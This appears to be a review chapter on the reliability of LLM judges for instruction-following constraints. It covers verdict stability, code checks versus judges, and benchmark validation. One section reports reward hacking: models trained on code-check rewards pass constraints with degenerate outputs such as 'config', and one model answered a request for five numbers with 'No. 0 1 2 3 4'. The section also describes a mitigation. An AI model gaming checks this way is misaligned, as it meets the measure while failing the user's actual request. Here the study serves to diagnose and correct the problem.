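But judges are not always lenient, and one that passes half-finished work can still find fault with work that people accept. GPT-5.2 raised many false alarms on MCJudgeBench. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the violations that human experts found, but were stricter than the experts overall. The paper suggests that judges and experts read partial fulfilment differently.

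Some benchmarks avoid the problem by merging "partial" with "not satisfied" after the judge has answered. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades research reports, this raised macro-F1 against human labels from 0.53–0.57 to 0.72–0.76. *DRBench Pro* (2026) made the same comparison on 3,695 verdicts about research reports.

| Judge in *DRBench Pro* | Macro-F1, three labels | Macro-F1, two labels |
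|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 |

Some of this gain is arithmetic, because the judges' verdicts are the same in both columns and confusing "partial" with "not satisfied" no longer counts as an error. Random guessing would also improve, from about 0.33 with three equally common labels to 0.50 with two. *ResearchRubrics* concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good responses from bad ones. The higher agreement supports the first half of that claim but doesn't test the second.

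Merging "partial" and "not satisfied" helps most when a judge has trouble telling them apart. That was probably DeepSeek V4 Pro's main difficulty, since it rose from last place to second after the merger. Merging would help the judges on MCJudgeBench less, because a partly satisfied constraint that a judge labels "yes" would still be a missed violation.

Another option is to state in the prompt how to score partial satisfaction. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) allows only two verdicts and specifies that partial satisfaction counts as 0, so the judge doesn't have to choose how to score it. The human labels have to follow the same rule, or the judge will be marked wrong for applying it.

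### How often verdicts change

Lee and colleagues measured stability in three ways.

- **Repeated sampling.** They ran each judge five times on identical input at temperature 1. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and at 0 the model should always pick the likeliest one. A constraint counts as unstable if the five verdicts are not all the same.
- **Reworded prompts.** They changed the order of the constraints, the format of the list or the order of the prompt's sections. The rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the verdict under the original prompt, at temperature 0.
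- **Reworded responses.** They compared the verdicts on each of the 201 rewrites with those on the original response, again at temperature 0.

They also calculated a pairwise rate, which is how often two of the five repeated runs disagree. If four runs return "yes" and one returns "partial", the constraint counts as 1 in the first rate and 0.4 in the pairwise rate, because 4 of its 10 pairs of runs disagree. The table shows percentages and leaves out answers that the researchers' program could not read.

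| Judge | Reasoning | Any change in five runs | Two runs disagree | Reworded prompt | Reworded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Off | 2.9 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | On | 14.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Off | 5.7 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | On | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | On | 6.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 7.4 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
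| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 14.8 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 9.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 14.7 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Off | 24.2 | 12.8 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None available | 35.4 | 18.1 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

The two small open models were much less stable than the others under repeated sampling. Qwen3.5-4B changed its verdict on nearly a quarter of the constraints. But at temperature 0, rewording the prompt affected it no more than it affected several proprietary judges, so such a model is better used as a judge at a low temperature. Rewording often made Llama 3.2 3B answer in the wrong format, and if these answers count as changes, its rate of changed verdicts rises from 10.5% to 27.6%.

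A judge can be stable without being accurate. Haiku 4.5 without reasoning had the lowest rate of changed verdicts under repeated sampling but only a middling macro-F1. The ranking of judges by stability can also differ between tasks. In pairwise comparisons of chat answers, *Reliability without Validity* found Gemini 3.1 Pro more stable across repeated runs than Sonnet 4.6, and Sonnet 4.6 more stable than Haiku 4.5.

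Lee and colleagues conclude that rewording the response generally changes fewer verdicts than repeated sampling does. This holds in 10 of the 11 settings using the "any change" column, which counts a change if any of five runs differs, whereas each rewrite is compared with the original only once. The pairwise column is a fairer benchmark, and by that measure rewording the response changed more verdicts than repeated sampling in 6 of the 11 settings.

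### Separating rewording from ordinary noise

Some of the changes under rewording would have happened anyway, because judges can change their verdicts on identical input even at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature 0. The judge gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs, and the average flip rate was 6.4%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%, but GPT-4.1-mini's only from 13.9% to 7.9%. The paper attributes the remaining flips to technical causes such as rounding and how providers batch requests.

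Choosing between two similar answers is probably less clear-cut than checking most constraints, so these rates don't carry over directly. Still, Lee and colleagues do not report rerunning the unchanged prompt at temperature 0, which would have shown how much of their 3% to 11% comes from rewording.

The runs with reasoning may not have used a temperature of 0. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*, the model accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is off and otherwise returns an error. Claude on Amazon's cloud service likewise doesn't allow changes to the temperature while thinking is on, according to AWS's guide *Extended thinking*. The reasoning runs of GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models therefore probably used the providers' default settings, with ordinary sampling noise.

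The pairwise column roughly shows how much that matters. With reasoning, two identical runs of Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 7.4% of the constraints, while reworded prompts and reworded responses each changed the verdict on 7.2%. Rewording may have had no effect of its own there, and the figures for GPT-5.2 with reasoning are nearly as close. Without reasoning, identical runs of Haiku disagreed on only 1.6% of the constraints, even at temperature 1, but reworded prompts changed 5.7% of the verdicts, so the wording clearly made a difference. It also did for Sonnet 4.6, with and without reasoning.

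### What reasoning changed

Lee and colleagues tested four models with and without reasoning, and macro-F1 was higher with reasoning in all four, by 0.02 to 0.05. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained the most, although its accuracy fell from 0.855 to 0.836. It presumably answered "yes" less often with reasoning, which would improve its results on the rarer labels but make it misjudge more of the 555 satisfied constraints.

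Reasoning had a much less uniform effect on stability. It slightly lowered every instability rate for Sonnet 4.6. Under repeated sampling, it doubled the share of unstable constraints for Flash-Lite and raised it almost fivefold for Haiku 4.5. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 became less stable under repeated sampling and slightly more stable under rewording.

One plausible explanation is that a judge without reasoning samples little more than the label itself, while a judge with reasoning first generates a long text that differs from run to run. On a borderline constraint, that text may focus on what the response includes in one run and on what it lacks in another. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that reasoning changes how judges decide borderline cases.

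*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) seems to contradict this, since its judges became less consistent when the prompt told them not to explain their verdicts. But those judges assessed whole answers, and one measure of their consistency was whether they preferred the answer they had scored higher. Reasoning could improve this kind of consistency and still make the verdict on a single constraint vary from run to run.

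### Which verdicts changed

Several proprietary judges were least stable under rewording on faithfulness constraints, which require a response to stay true to a text the user supplied. Some judges also changed their verdicts unusually often on factuality and plausibility, which they have to check against their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 was unstable on both types under repeated sampling as well. The small open models were unstable on a wider range of types. Verdicts on surface features of the text, such as a required word or layout, tended to be more stable under rewording, but a stable verdict can still be wrong, because a judge can miscount the same way every time.

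For most judges, verdicts changed most often on instructions with only two constraints. Lee and colleagues suggest that a longer list divides the task into clearer questions. But the short and long lists come from different instructions, so the cause may be the content of the short lists rather than their length. Testing the same response with shorter and longer lists would separate the two explanations.

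Rewording made correct verdicts wrong about as often as it made wrong verdicts correct. When prompts were reworded, between 42% and 64% of these changes were from right to wrong across the 11 settings. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the highest share, with about 89 of its 1,959 verdicts becoming wrong and 50 becoming right, which lowered its accuracy by two percentage points. When responses were reworded, the range was 31% to 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained more correct verdicts than it lost.

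Judges start with about 80% of their verdicts right, so if verdicts changed at random, most changes would make a right verdict wrong. An even split between corrections and new errors therefore means that wrong verdicts are more likely to change. For Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, the published rates imply that a reworded prompt changed about 3% of the right verdicts and 23% of the wrong ones. This makes a changed verdict a good candidate for a human check. But repeating the question will leave most errors undetected, because more than three quarters of Sonnet's wrong verdicts stayed the same under a given rewording. A judge can also repeat a verdict while giving different reasons for it.

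## Length, counting, format and forbidden words: judges compared with code

When a program can check whether a response met a constraint, the reference label takes almost no effort to produce and doesn't change between runs. A judge's error rate should therefore be easiest to measure on these constraints. The published evidence is surprisingly limited, perhaps because researchers who have a working program see little reason to run a judge as well. Programs also make mistakes, including in some benchmarks that use code as the reference.

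### How a code check decides

A check in the style of IFEval takes the response, the name of a test and a few arguments. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, gives an example in which a user asks for tips for managing stress, with at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The program receives the names of two tests, one for bullets and one for words, with the arguments "3" and "less than 100", and returns true or false for each. In training, the model gets a reward of 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't evaluate the advice itself.

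Code can check each of these constraints with a short test. For a word limit, the program splits the text into words and compares the count with the limit. For bullets, it counts the lines that begin with a bullet mark. For JSON, it passes the response to a parser, which returns either data or an error. For a forbidden word or letter, it searches the text.

Zhou and colleagues keep IFEval's tests simple by including in the instructions the markers that the code looks for. In one test, the model is told to separate paragraphs with three asterisks. Titles must be in double angle brackets. People who ask for "three paragraphs and a title" don't normally add such rules, so code that works well on IFEval's 541 prompts may have trouble with ordinary requests.

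Even when code does the checking, the verdict sometimes depends on details that are unlikely to matter to users. In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of IFEval's instructions under the strict check and 85.4% under the loose one, which allows asterisks and an extra first or last line. For PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, the figures were 55.8% and 59.1%. Every response that passes the strict check also passes the loose one, so the choice of check changed about 2% of the verdicts on GPT-4 and 3% of those on PaLM 2 S.

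### Why a judge may estimate a count

A language model receives text as a series of numbers rather than as words or letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words but can also be fragments, punctuation marks or words with a space attached, and replaces each token with a number. A 50-word response may be 60 tokens or 80, depending on the words it uses. The model also has no direct access to the letters inside a token, so a ban on the letter "e" is harder for the model than it looks.

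A model that has to answer immediately can't count the words one by one, so it can only give a number that seems plausible for a text of that size. A judge with room for reasoning can do better by writing out the words with a running number. This works for a 50-word product description, but it is slow for a 500-word essay, and one skipped word makes the total wrong. A judge that can run a program avoids the problem because the program does the counting, but the result still depends on how the judge defined a word.

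### An audit of two HR applications

If judges estimate length instead of counting words, their estimates should vary when they grade the same text repeatedly. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested this with two simulated human resources applications. One turns notes about an employee into a performance review of at most 200 words, and the other writes a "career vision statement" of at most 500. Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and the much smaller DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B) wrote outputs for 80 invented employees, which gave 320 texts. The same four models then each graded every text 90 times at temperature 0.

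Shergadwala had Gemini 3 Pro break each application's prompt into yes/no questions, which human experts then reviewed. The method, called Scoped Instruction Decomposition, classifies an instruction as objective if it has a true or false answer, as a requirement for valid JSON does, and subjective if it concerns something like tone. It also classifies an instruction as conditional if it applies only in some cases, such as adding a sentence about future responsibilities when an employee is ready for promotion.

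The study leaves out conditional instructions, such as including a sentence about promotion if the employee is ready for it. Its reason is that when the sentence is missing, a judge can't tell whether the employee wasn't ready or the model ignored the instruction. That would be true if the judge saw only the output, but the judges in this study could have checked, because their prompt included the original instructions with the employee's details filled in. Eight objective and seven subjective questions remained for each application.

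The judges wrote a brief justification for each question and then answered yes or no. *Verdict stability* is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer about the same text. *Reasoning stability* applies the idea to the justifications. A program extracts the core of each one: the number for a word limit, the quoted phrase for a question about exact wording, or the whole statement, without filler words, for most others. A small language model converts these extracts into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar, and the program groups those that nearly coincide. The score is the size of the largest group, $C_{\text{dominant}}$, as a percentage of the $N$ runs:

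$$R_{\text{stab}} = \frac{|C_{\text{dominant}}|}{N} \times 100$$

Suppose a judge grades a review ten times and answers "yes, within 200 words" every time. The judge's word count is 155 in four of the justifications, 160 in three, and 148, 171 and 182 in the other three. Verdict stability is 100%, but reasoning stability is 40%, the share of justifications with the most common count.

The table shows selected questions, averaged over all judges and writers.

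| Question (published January 2026) | Verdict stability | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | 99.6% | 19.4% |
| Vision statement has at most 500 words | 99.99% | 29.8% |
| Review contains at least two of the listed project examples | 100% | 95.9% |
| Statement contains at least two of the listed skills | 100% | 92.3% |
| Review has exactly the two required JSON keys | 100% | 71.9% |
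| Review is valid JSON | 100% | 87.8% |
| Statement repeats a career goal word for word | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Review avoids absolute terms such as "always" and "never" | 100% | 46.5% |

On the 200-word limit, the number the judges gave most often appeared in only about 17 of 90 runs. They were evidently not counting, and the prompt left them little room to count because it asked for a brief explanation. The published averages don't show whether the DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers, was more consistent than the rest. Counting project examples was easier, because a judge only has to find two phrases and can quote them.

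The 19% score depends on the number of runs, so it isn't a fixed property of these judges. With five runs the score was 33%, and it couldn't have been below 20%, because the largest group has at least one member out of five. The measure can also understate agreement in free text, because two wordings of the same reason, such as "No absolute terms appear" and "The review avoids words like 'always'", may be put in different groups. Shergadwala attributes the low score for absolute terms to the lack of a fixed piece of evidence to cite, but paraphrasing could also explain part of it.

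In the table, the judges' verdicts were least stable on whether the statement repeated a career goal word for word, as required, which a program can check with one search. Their reasons on this question were very stable, so unstable reasons are a poor predictor of unstable verdicts.

Shergadwala reports that the 8B judge's agreement fell to 88.6% on whether a review's first sentence contained both the employee's name and the review period. This doesn't fit the study's own average for that question, which was 99.7% across the 16 combinations of judge and writer. A single combination at 88.6% would have lowered the average to 99.3% or less. The reasoning stability for the same question was also 88.6% in the 20-run group, so the number may come from the wrong table.

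### What a repeated verdict shows

Shergadwala calls the combination of steady verdicts and shifting reasons a "stability trap", because an auditor who looks only at the verdicts would conclude that the judges are reliable. The warning is fair, but the study doesn't show that the verdicts were wrong. A judge that counts 155 words in a 160-word review in one run and 182 in the next has still given the correct verdict both times, despite miscounting.

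The effect of a miscount depends on how close the text is to the limit and whether the judge underestimates length on average. Suppose the limit is 200 words and a judge's estimates vary from run to run with a standard deviation of ten words.

| Real length | Average estimate | Runs that answer "within the limit" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 150 | over 99.9% | Within |
| 195 words | 195 | 69% | Within |
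| 220 words | 180 | 98% | Over |

Stability is almost the same in the first and last rows, although the judge is nearly always right in one and nearly always wrong in the other. Near-perfect stability on the 500-word limit could simply mean that most vision statements were far shorter than 500 words. A script could have quickly counted the words in all 320 outputs and shown how many verdicts were correct. Shergadwala acknowledges that the study measured consistency, not accuracy.

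High agreement can also hide unreliable verdicts on rare violations. For the check that the headline of the vision statement contains an active verb about the future, verdict stability was 99.8%, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.52. Shergadwala treats the low kappa as a statistical artifact of lopsided answers and prefers Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, which gives 0.996. But suppose four of 1,000 outputs break a rule, and a judge flags each of those four in half of its runs and never flags the others. Two runs would agree on 99.8% of the outputs on average, with an AC1 of 0.998 and a kappa of 0.50. These values are close to the published ones, even though the judge misses each violation half the time. The published data don't show whether anything like this happened, but the low kappa is a reason to check.

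Shergadwala recommends using code to check everything that code can verify. This is good advice, but it is based more on what programs can do than on any error the study measured.

### Judges and code on the same responses

In 2024, Ferraz and colleagues measured GPT-4's errors as a judge by having it grade the same responses as IFEval's code. GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 62.9, while always answering "satisfied" would score about 40. GPT-4 clearly detected some violations, but it was far too inaccurate to replace the program.

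That figure covers all of IFEval's constraint types together. Wen and colleagues found that judges did comparatively well on numerical and format constraints, but most of the labels in their study came from people. Pan and colleagues' results on quantities, formats and exclusions rely on labels from other models. None of the three sources gives a judge's error rate against code for word limits or forbidden words separately, or shows how that rate changes with the judge's size or access to a counting tool. The best guess is that large judges with reasoning are good at checking whether a response has three bullets, but bad at checking a 200-word limit when the response is close to it.

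Some newer systems combine the two methods. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents NSVIF, a verifier that works in four steps.

1. A language model extracts the constraints from the instruction and writes down how they relate. For the water-bottle request, all five must hold. For "English if the painting contains an animal, otherwise Chinese", the formula has a branch.
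2. The model labels each constraint as logical, such as a keyword or a schema, or semantic, such as a positive tone.
3. For each logical constraint it writes a Python program, and for each semantic one it writes a short judging prompt. The system then runs all of them.
4. A logic solver combines the results and reports whether the response follows the instruction as a whole, along with the constraints that failed.

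Su and colleagues tested NSVIF on VIFBench, a set of 820 labelled responses, and report that it significantly outperformed judges working alone. Its weak point is that a language model writes the code. If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts to repair it before a judge takes over, but a program that tests the wrong thing without crashing triggers no repair. If the model overlooks a constraint in the first step, that constraint is never checked.

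Benchmarks also commonly split the checking between code and a judge. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), for example, checks formatting and wording with code and uses GPT-4o-mini for questions of meaning.

Judges can also be too strict about format. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) used a language model to check 200 outputs against formatting and structural instructions, with a prompt that called for strict judgments. Researchers then reviewed the verdicts by hand. In the audited sample, every disagreement came from an overly cautious verdict, not a real violation. Most of the flags concerned style or loosely specified requirements such as conciseness. The strict prompt explains much of this, so the result is better evidence about prompts than about judges in general. Still, it suggests that unclear format instructions can produce false alarms as well as missed violations.

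RewardBench 2 and PPE also use constraints that code can check, but like LLMBar they test how well a judge chooses between responses. Choosing is sometimes easier than judging a single response. If the limit is 50 words and two answers have 48 and 90, a judge can pick the right one by noticing which is shorter, but it would have to count if they had 48 and 52. A high score therefore doesn't show how often the judge would accept a 52-word answer on its own.

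### When the code is wrong

*Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy* (2025), which tested explanations with a 35-word limit, describes that constraint as "unambiguous and mechanically verifiable". The second adjective is right, but the first isn't quite. Take this sentence:

> The state-of-the-art model answers in under a second, without any extra cost.

A sentence containing "state-of-the-art" might have 12 words if a program splits the text only at spaces, and 15 if it also splits at hyphens. Most people would probably accept 12, though "state of the art" without hyphens is plainly four words. The three-word difference is almost 9% of a 35-word limit. A product description that contains the phrase once and has 48 words by the first method has 51 by the second, so it meets a 50-word limit only by the first.

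A program can count words by collecting unbroken runs of letters and digits or by splitting only at spaces, and neither method is always better. The first avoids counting punctuation but turns "don't" into two words. The second keeps "don't" together but counts a bullet mark followed by a space as a word, so a bulleted list with three items and 49 real words comes to 52. IFEval's list of instructions includes "at most N words" without defining a word, and a user who asks for 50 words hasn't defined one either.

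A simple safeguard is to count in two ways and have a person review only the responses where the two counts lead to different verdicts. There will usually be few of these, but they are also the responses on which a judge and a program are most likely to disagree, and the judge's apparent error may only reflect a different definition of what to count.

Sentences are harder still. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026), which has models produce small sets of Python checks, prints one that tests whether a keyword appears in a given sentence. It ends a sentence wherever a full stop, exclamation mark or question mark comes before a space, and also at every line break. "Dr. Lee hiked home." therefore becomes two sentences, and a heading on its own line becomes a sentence too. On the other hand, the program sees only one sentence in the following text, because a quotation mark stands between the full stop and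 the space:

> She said "stop." Then she left.

The program also finds the keyword and the sentence number by searching the user's instruction for a fixed phrase. If the user words the request differently, the search finds nothing, so this check never tests the constraint.

A mistake in counting sentences can affect several verdicts. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, graded responses from 15 models with 36 kinds of code check and up to 12 constraints at a time. Failures were nearly independent of each other, but a response with the wrong number of sentences failed every constraint that used that number. A correct response would fail the same constraints if the program split its sentences wrongly.

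Vasileva reduced other errors by removing bold type, italics and headings before running character-level checks. The models also had to put their answers between tags so that the program would grade only the answer. Twelve of the 15 models did this at least 90% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 47% of its responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. When the tags were missing, the program graded the whole response, including any leaked reasoning, so a 50-word answer could fail because of the reasoning around it. Vasileva counts missing tags as a failure to follow instructions, which is defensible, but Kimi K2.6's low rate of 15.5% on single constraints may partly result from the program grading text outside the answer.

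Code has one advantage over most judges here, because it can measure how far a response missed the target. When the target is exactly 50 words, Vasileva's checks give a 48-word response a score of about 0.96, even though it fails the constraint.

A mismatch between the instruction and the test can be hard to notice. The stress request in *AM-Thinking-v1* asks for *at least* three bullet points, but IFEval describes its bullet test as requiring *exactly* N, and the only argument in the printed example is the number 3. If the test works as described, a response with four bullets would get no reward even though it does what the user asked. A judge that reads the instruction would pass the response, which would count as the judge's mistake if agreement were measured against the code.

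### Passing the check without answering the request

Code can correctly verify that a response met its constraint even when the response answers the user's request poorly. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, examined this problem on IFBench, a benchmark that adds code-checkable constraints to users' requests. They had three strong judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request itself.

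DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request scored 9.33 without constraints. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This passed the code check, but the judges gave it 2.00. All the frontier models in this comparison answered well without constraints and worse with them, and the models with the highest code scores dropped the most. According to Yoon and colleagues, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis measures instruction following using only IFBench's code scores, so its ranking would not show this drop.

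The effect is stronger when the check is also the training reward. Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with a reward based only on the code checks. The average share of responses that passed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell by 2.05 points where the response failed before training and passed afterwards, and by 1.26 points even where it passed both times.

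One prompt contained a question about what a Python function does and a rule against repeating any word more than five times. The original model gave a useful explanation that passed the check. After training, the model answered only "config", which also passes. Researchers call this reward hacking, where the model learns to satisfy the measure instead of its purpose. Shorter responses have fewer chances to break such a rule, and after training, responses became much shorter on constraints about words, where the original models had performed worst.

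The quality ratings have weaknesses because they come from judges. The rating prompt rewards depth and creativity, and a difficult constraint can lower both even in a genuine attempt, so part of the drop in frontier models' ratings may be unavoidable. But some failures are clear without a judge, such as answering "config" when asked to explain a function.

To counter the problem, Yoon and colleagues added a bonus that depends on how probable the original model would find the response if it had seen only the request. This probability is low for a bare "config" in answer to a question about code. The bonus applies only when the probability lies between those of two reference responses that the original model wrote, one with the constraint and one without it. The upper bound is needed because rewarding high probability without a limit made a model produce long, repetitive text. With this method,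 called CaLIF, quality stayed at 4.59 and the share of passing responses rose to 34.6%, but that increase was less than half of the one without the bonus.

They also tried replacing the probability bonus with a judge, so that code checked the constraint and the judge rated the answer. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with thinking on, this gave higher quality than CaLIF (5.23 or 5.32, depending on the judge, against 4.95), but slightly fewer responses passed (39.3% or 41.0% against 43.3%). The training judge used the same rating prompt as the final evaluation, which favours the judge-trained model on quality. Even so, the result supports using code to check constraints and a judge to rate quality.

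These cases also make it harder to use code as a reference for judges. Two of Ferraz and colleagues' prompts include the rule that a response must perform the main task. A judge that followed this rule would reject "No. 0 1 2 3 4", but the code accepts it, so the judge's verdict would count as an error.

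## Benchmarks that test their own judge on a sample

Researchers who build a benchmark around a judge usually check the judge on a small sample and report the result in a paragraph or two. For three recent benchmarks, the results were between 0.72 and 0.95. These results are little help in deciding which judge is best, because the samples contain different kinds of violations and the papers use different statistics.

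### An agreement of 0.82 with two experts

*Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, published in January 2026, tests how well models write marketing emails, product reviews, FAQ entries and internal memos under up to 20 constraints at once. Code checks 12 of its 21 constraints, and GPT-4o-mini judges the other nine, which include keeping a consistent tone, avoiding contradictions and giving evidence for every claim.

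The researchers tested the judge on 250 responses, selected at random but with every judged constraint covered. Two experts answered yes or no to whether each response met one constraint. The judge's agreement was 0.82 with one expert and 0.83 with the other, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. The researchers conclude that the judge is highly reliable.

The paper doesn't name the statistic, which is most likely plain agreement or Cohen's kappa. The choice matters a lot here because GPT-4o-mini finds so few violations. The published compliance rates show that it passed about 95% of responses, averaged over the nine constraints and the seven models tested. A sample with the same mix would contain only about 13 flagged violations.

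| Estimate for 250 responses with 13 flags | If 0.82 is plain agreement | If 0.82 is kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements between the judge and the first expert | 45 | 4 or 5 |
| Disagreements between the two experts | 15 | 1 or 2 |
| Violations that the judge caught | At most 22% | About 83% |

(The kappa column assumes that the experts found about as many violations as the judge did.)

The judge caught at most about 22% of the violations. If all 13 of its flags were correct, the 45 disagreements would all be violations that it passed, so it would have caught 13 out of 58. If some flags were wrong, the share would be lower. A rule that passes every response would have agreed with the first expert on between 77% and 87% of them, so the judge may have done no better than that rule.

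Plain agreement is the more plausible reading, because a kappa of 0.94 would mean that two people differed on only one or two of 250 verdicts, even though some constraints are as vague as "use unambiguous language". The annotators of IF-RewardBench had a kappa of 0.67 before discussion. If the figures are plain agreement, the claim of high reliability doesn't follow, since the judge disagreed with each expert about three times as often as the experts disagreed with each other. The recall estimate is less certain, because it assumes the sample resembled the whole benchmark. If the researchers included more responses that the judge had flagged, its recall could be higher.

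The judge gives a score rather than a yes or no, so the comparison also required a cut-off. The main text describes a scale from 1 to 10, while the printed prompt uses 0 to 10 and labels 5 "neutral". For the benchmark's results, the researchers convert scores to fractions and count 0.5 or more as satisfied, so a neutral 5 passes. They presumably used the same cut-off for the comparison with the experts, but don't say so. Trying a cut-off of 6 or 8 on the same 250 responses would have shown how many missed violations were due to the cut-off.

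The experts also saw the original prompt, while the judge received only the text, a description of one constraint and, for some constraints, the product description.

On seven of the nine judged constraints, every model complied at least 97% of the time, with a single exception. The paper presents such rates as a sign that current models communicate clearly and consistently. According to the judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B didn't contradict itself once in roughly 2,000 responses. That may be true of short marketing texts, but a lenient judge would produce the same result. Separate agreement figures for each constraint would help distinguish these explanations, but 250 responses provide only about 28 per constraint, and 82% agreement on 28 responses has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

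### Deliberate violations in SEQUOR

A random sample of good responses contains few violations to test a judge on. *SEQUOR* (May 2026) avoids this problem by using pairs of answers, one meant to obey a constraint and one meant to break it. The table shows how often four candidate judges gave the intended verdict.

| Judge | Answers meant to obey | Answers meant to violate | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
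| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.9% | 98.1% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 87.9% | 98.4% | 93.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.3% | 98.8% | 93.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 91.1% | 98.6% | 94.9% |

Half of the answers violate a constraint, so the overall accuracy equals the balanced accuracy. The researchers chose gpt-oss-120b for the benchmark because it was nearly as accurate as GLM-4.7 and more efficient.

No judge in the earlier sections came close to catching 98% of natural violations. GLM-4.6, the version before GLM-4.7, caught an estimated 43% on IF-RewardBench. The way SEQUOR selected its constraints suggests that the difference between intentional and natural violations explains a good part of this gap. It can't explain all of it, because the two tests also use different constraints and GLM-4.6 had to judge whole lists.

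The benchmark's constraints come from real conversations and were then filtered with three judges. One filter removed constraints that models tend to satisfy without being told, keeping a constraint only if each judge found that at least 70% of ordinary answers failed it. The remaining pool includes "All responses must be snarky" and "Communicate completely in Dutch". A normal answer in English breaks either one, and the violation is visible from the first sentence.

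Another filter removed subjective constraints by keeping only those on which three judges, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-235B Instruct and GLM-4.7, reached the same verdict in at least 70% of 100 tasks. Three of the four candidates were therefore later tested on constraints they had already tended to agree on. RubricEval instead kept only constraints on which its judges had disagreed. On its Hard set, where two further models settled the labels, gpt-oss-120b had a balanced accuracy of only 75.9%. For an ordinary mix of constraints, its accuracy probably lies between its results on the two benchmarks. SEQUOR also leaves out content constraints, so its figures don't apply to them.

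The lower scores on answers meant to obey the constraint may partly reflect wrong labels, since a single "it" breaks a constraint such as "Don't use any pronouns". If the writing models failed to obey 8% of the time, a perfect judge would score 92% on these answers, barely more than GLM-4.7 did. The researchers don't report how many answers they inspected by hand or how many of those were mislabeled.

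Deliberate violations are still a reasonable test for part of what SEQUOR measures. Its conversations last 50 turns, and a model that forgets a constraint will answer as if the constraint didn't exist, which looks much like a deliberate violation. The validation doesn't cover the subtler violations that occur when a model remembers the constraint but makes a small mistake.

This makes the size of SEQUOR's main result uncertain. With one constraint, the average share of compliant answers fell by 26 points between the first turn and the last. The real decline is larger if gpt-oss-120b misses many subtle violations throughout. It is smaller if early violations are mostly small slips that the judge misses and late ones are mostly forgotten constraints that it catches. People could check which is true by labelling a few hundred natural answers from the early and late turns.

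### Expert-written requirements in AdvancedIF

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with people on responses that models had written in the ordinary way. The benchmark has 1,645 prompts, each with its own list of yes/no criteria. Human experts hired through the data company Surge wrote the prompts and criteria, and kept a prompt only if a model had failed to follow it. A prompt for hiking suggestions, for example, has criteria for the number of hikes, their order and the format of the times. The lists average six to ten criteria, depending on the category.

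OpenAI's o3-mini judges the responses, and a response counts as correct only if it passes every criterion. He and colleagues also trained their own judge, called a rubric verifier, to provide rewards for training other models. They first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on about 5,000 prompts for which experts had written a verdict and justification for each criterion. They then used reinforcement learning on about 14,000 prompts, where the reward was the share of verdicts that matched the experts'.

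To evaluate the judges, they set aside some of the human-labelled data and report what they call an average F1 score.

| Judge (November 2025) | Average F1 against human labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, untrained | 0.515 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini | 0.723 |

The paper doesn't say how many verdicts the test set contains, what share of them are violations, or how often people agreed with one another. It also doesn't specify whether F1 treats satisfied or violated criteria as the positive class, or what the average is taken over. Without these details, a score of 0.723 could be good or poor.

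- If it is violation F1, o3-mini did very well. On IF-RewardBench, people scored 0.744 and the best judge 0.681.
- If it is macro-F1, the result is ordinary. GPT-4-Turbo had 0.726 on EvalJudge in 2024 with the plain prompt, and missed nearly half of the violations.
- If it is the F1 for satisfied criteria, a rule that passes everything would do at least as well as soon as 57% of the criteria are satisfied.

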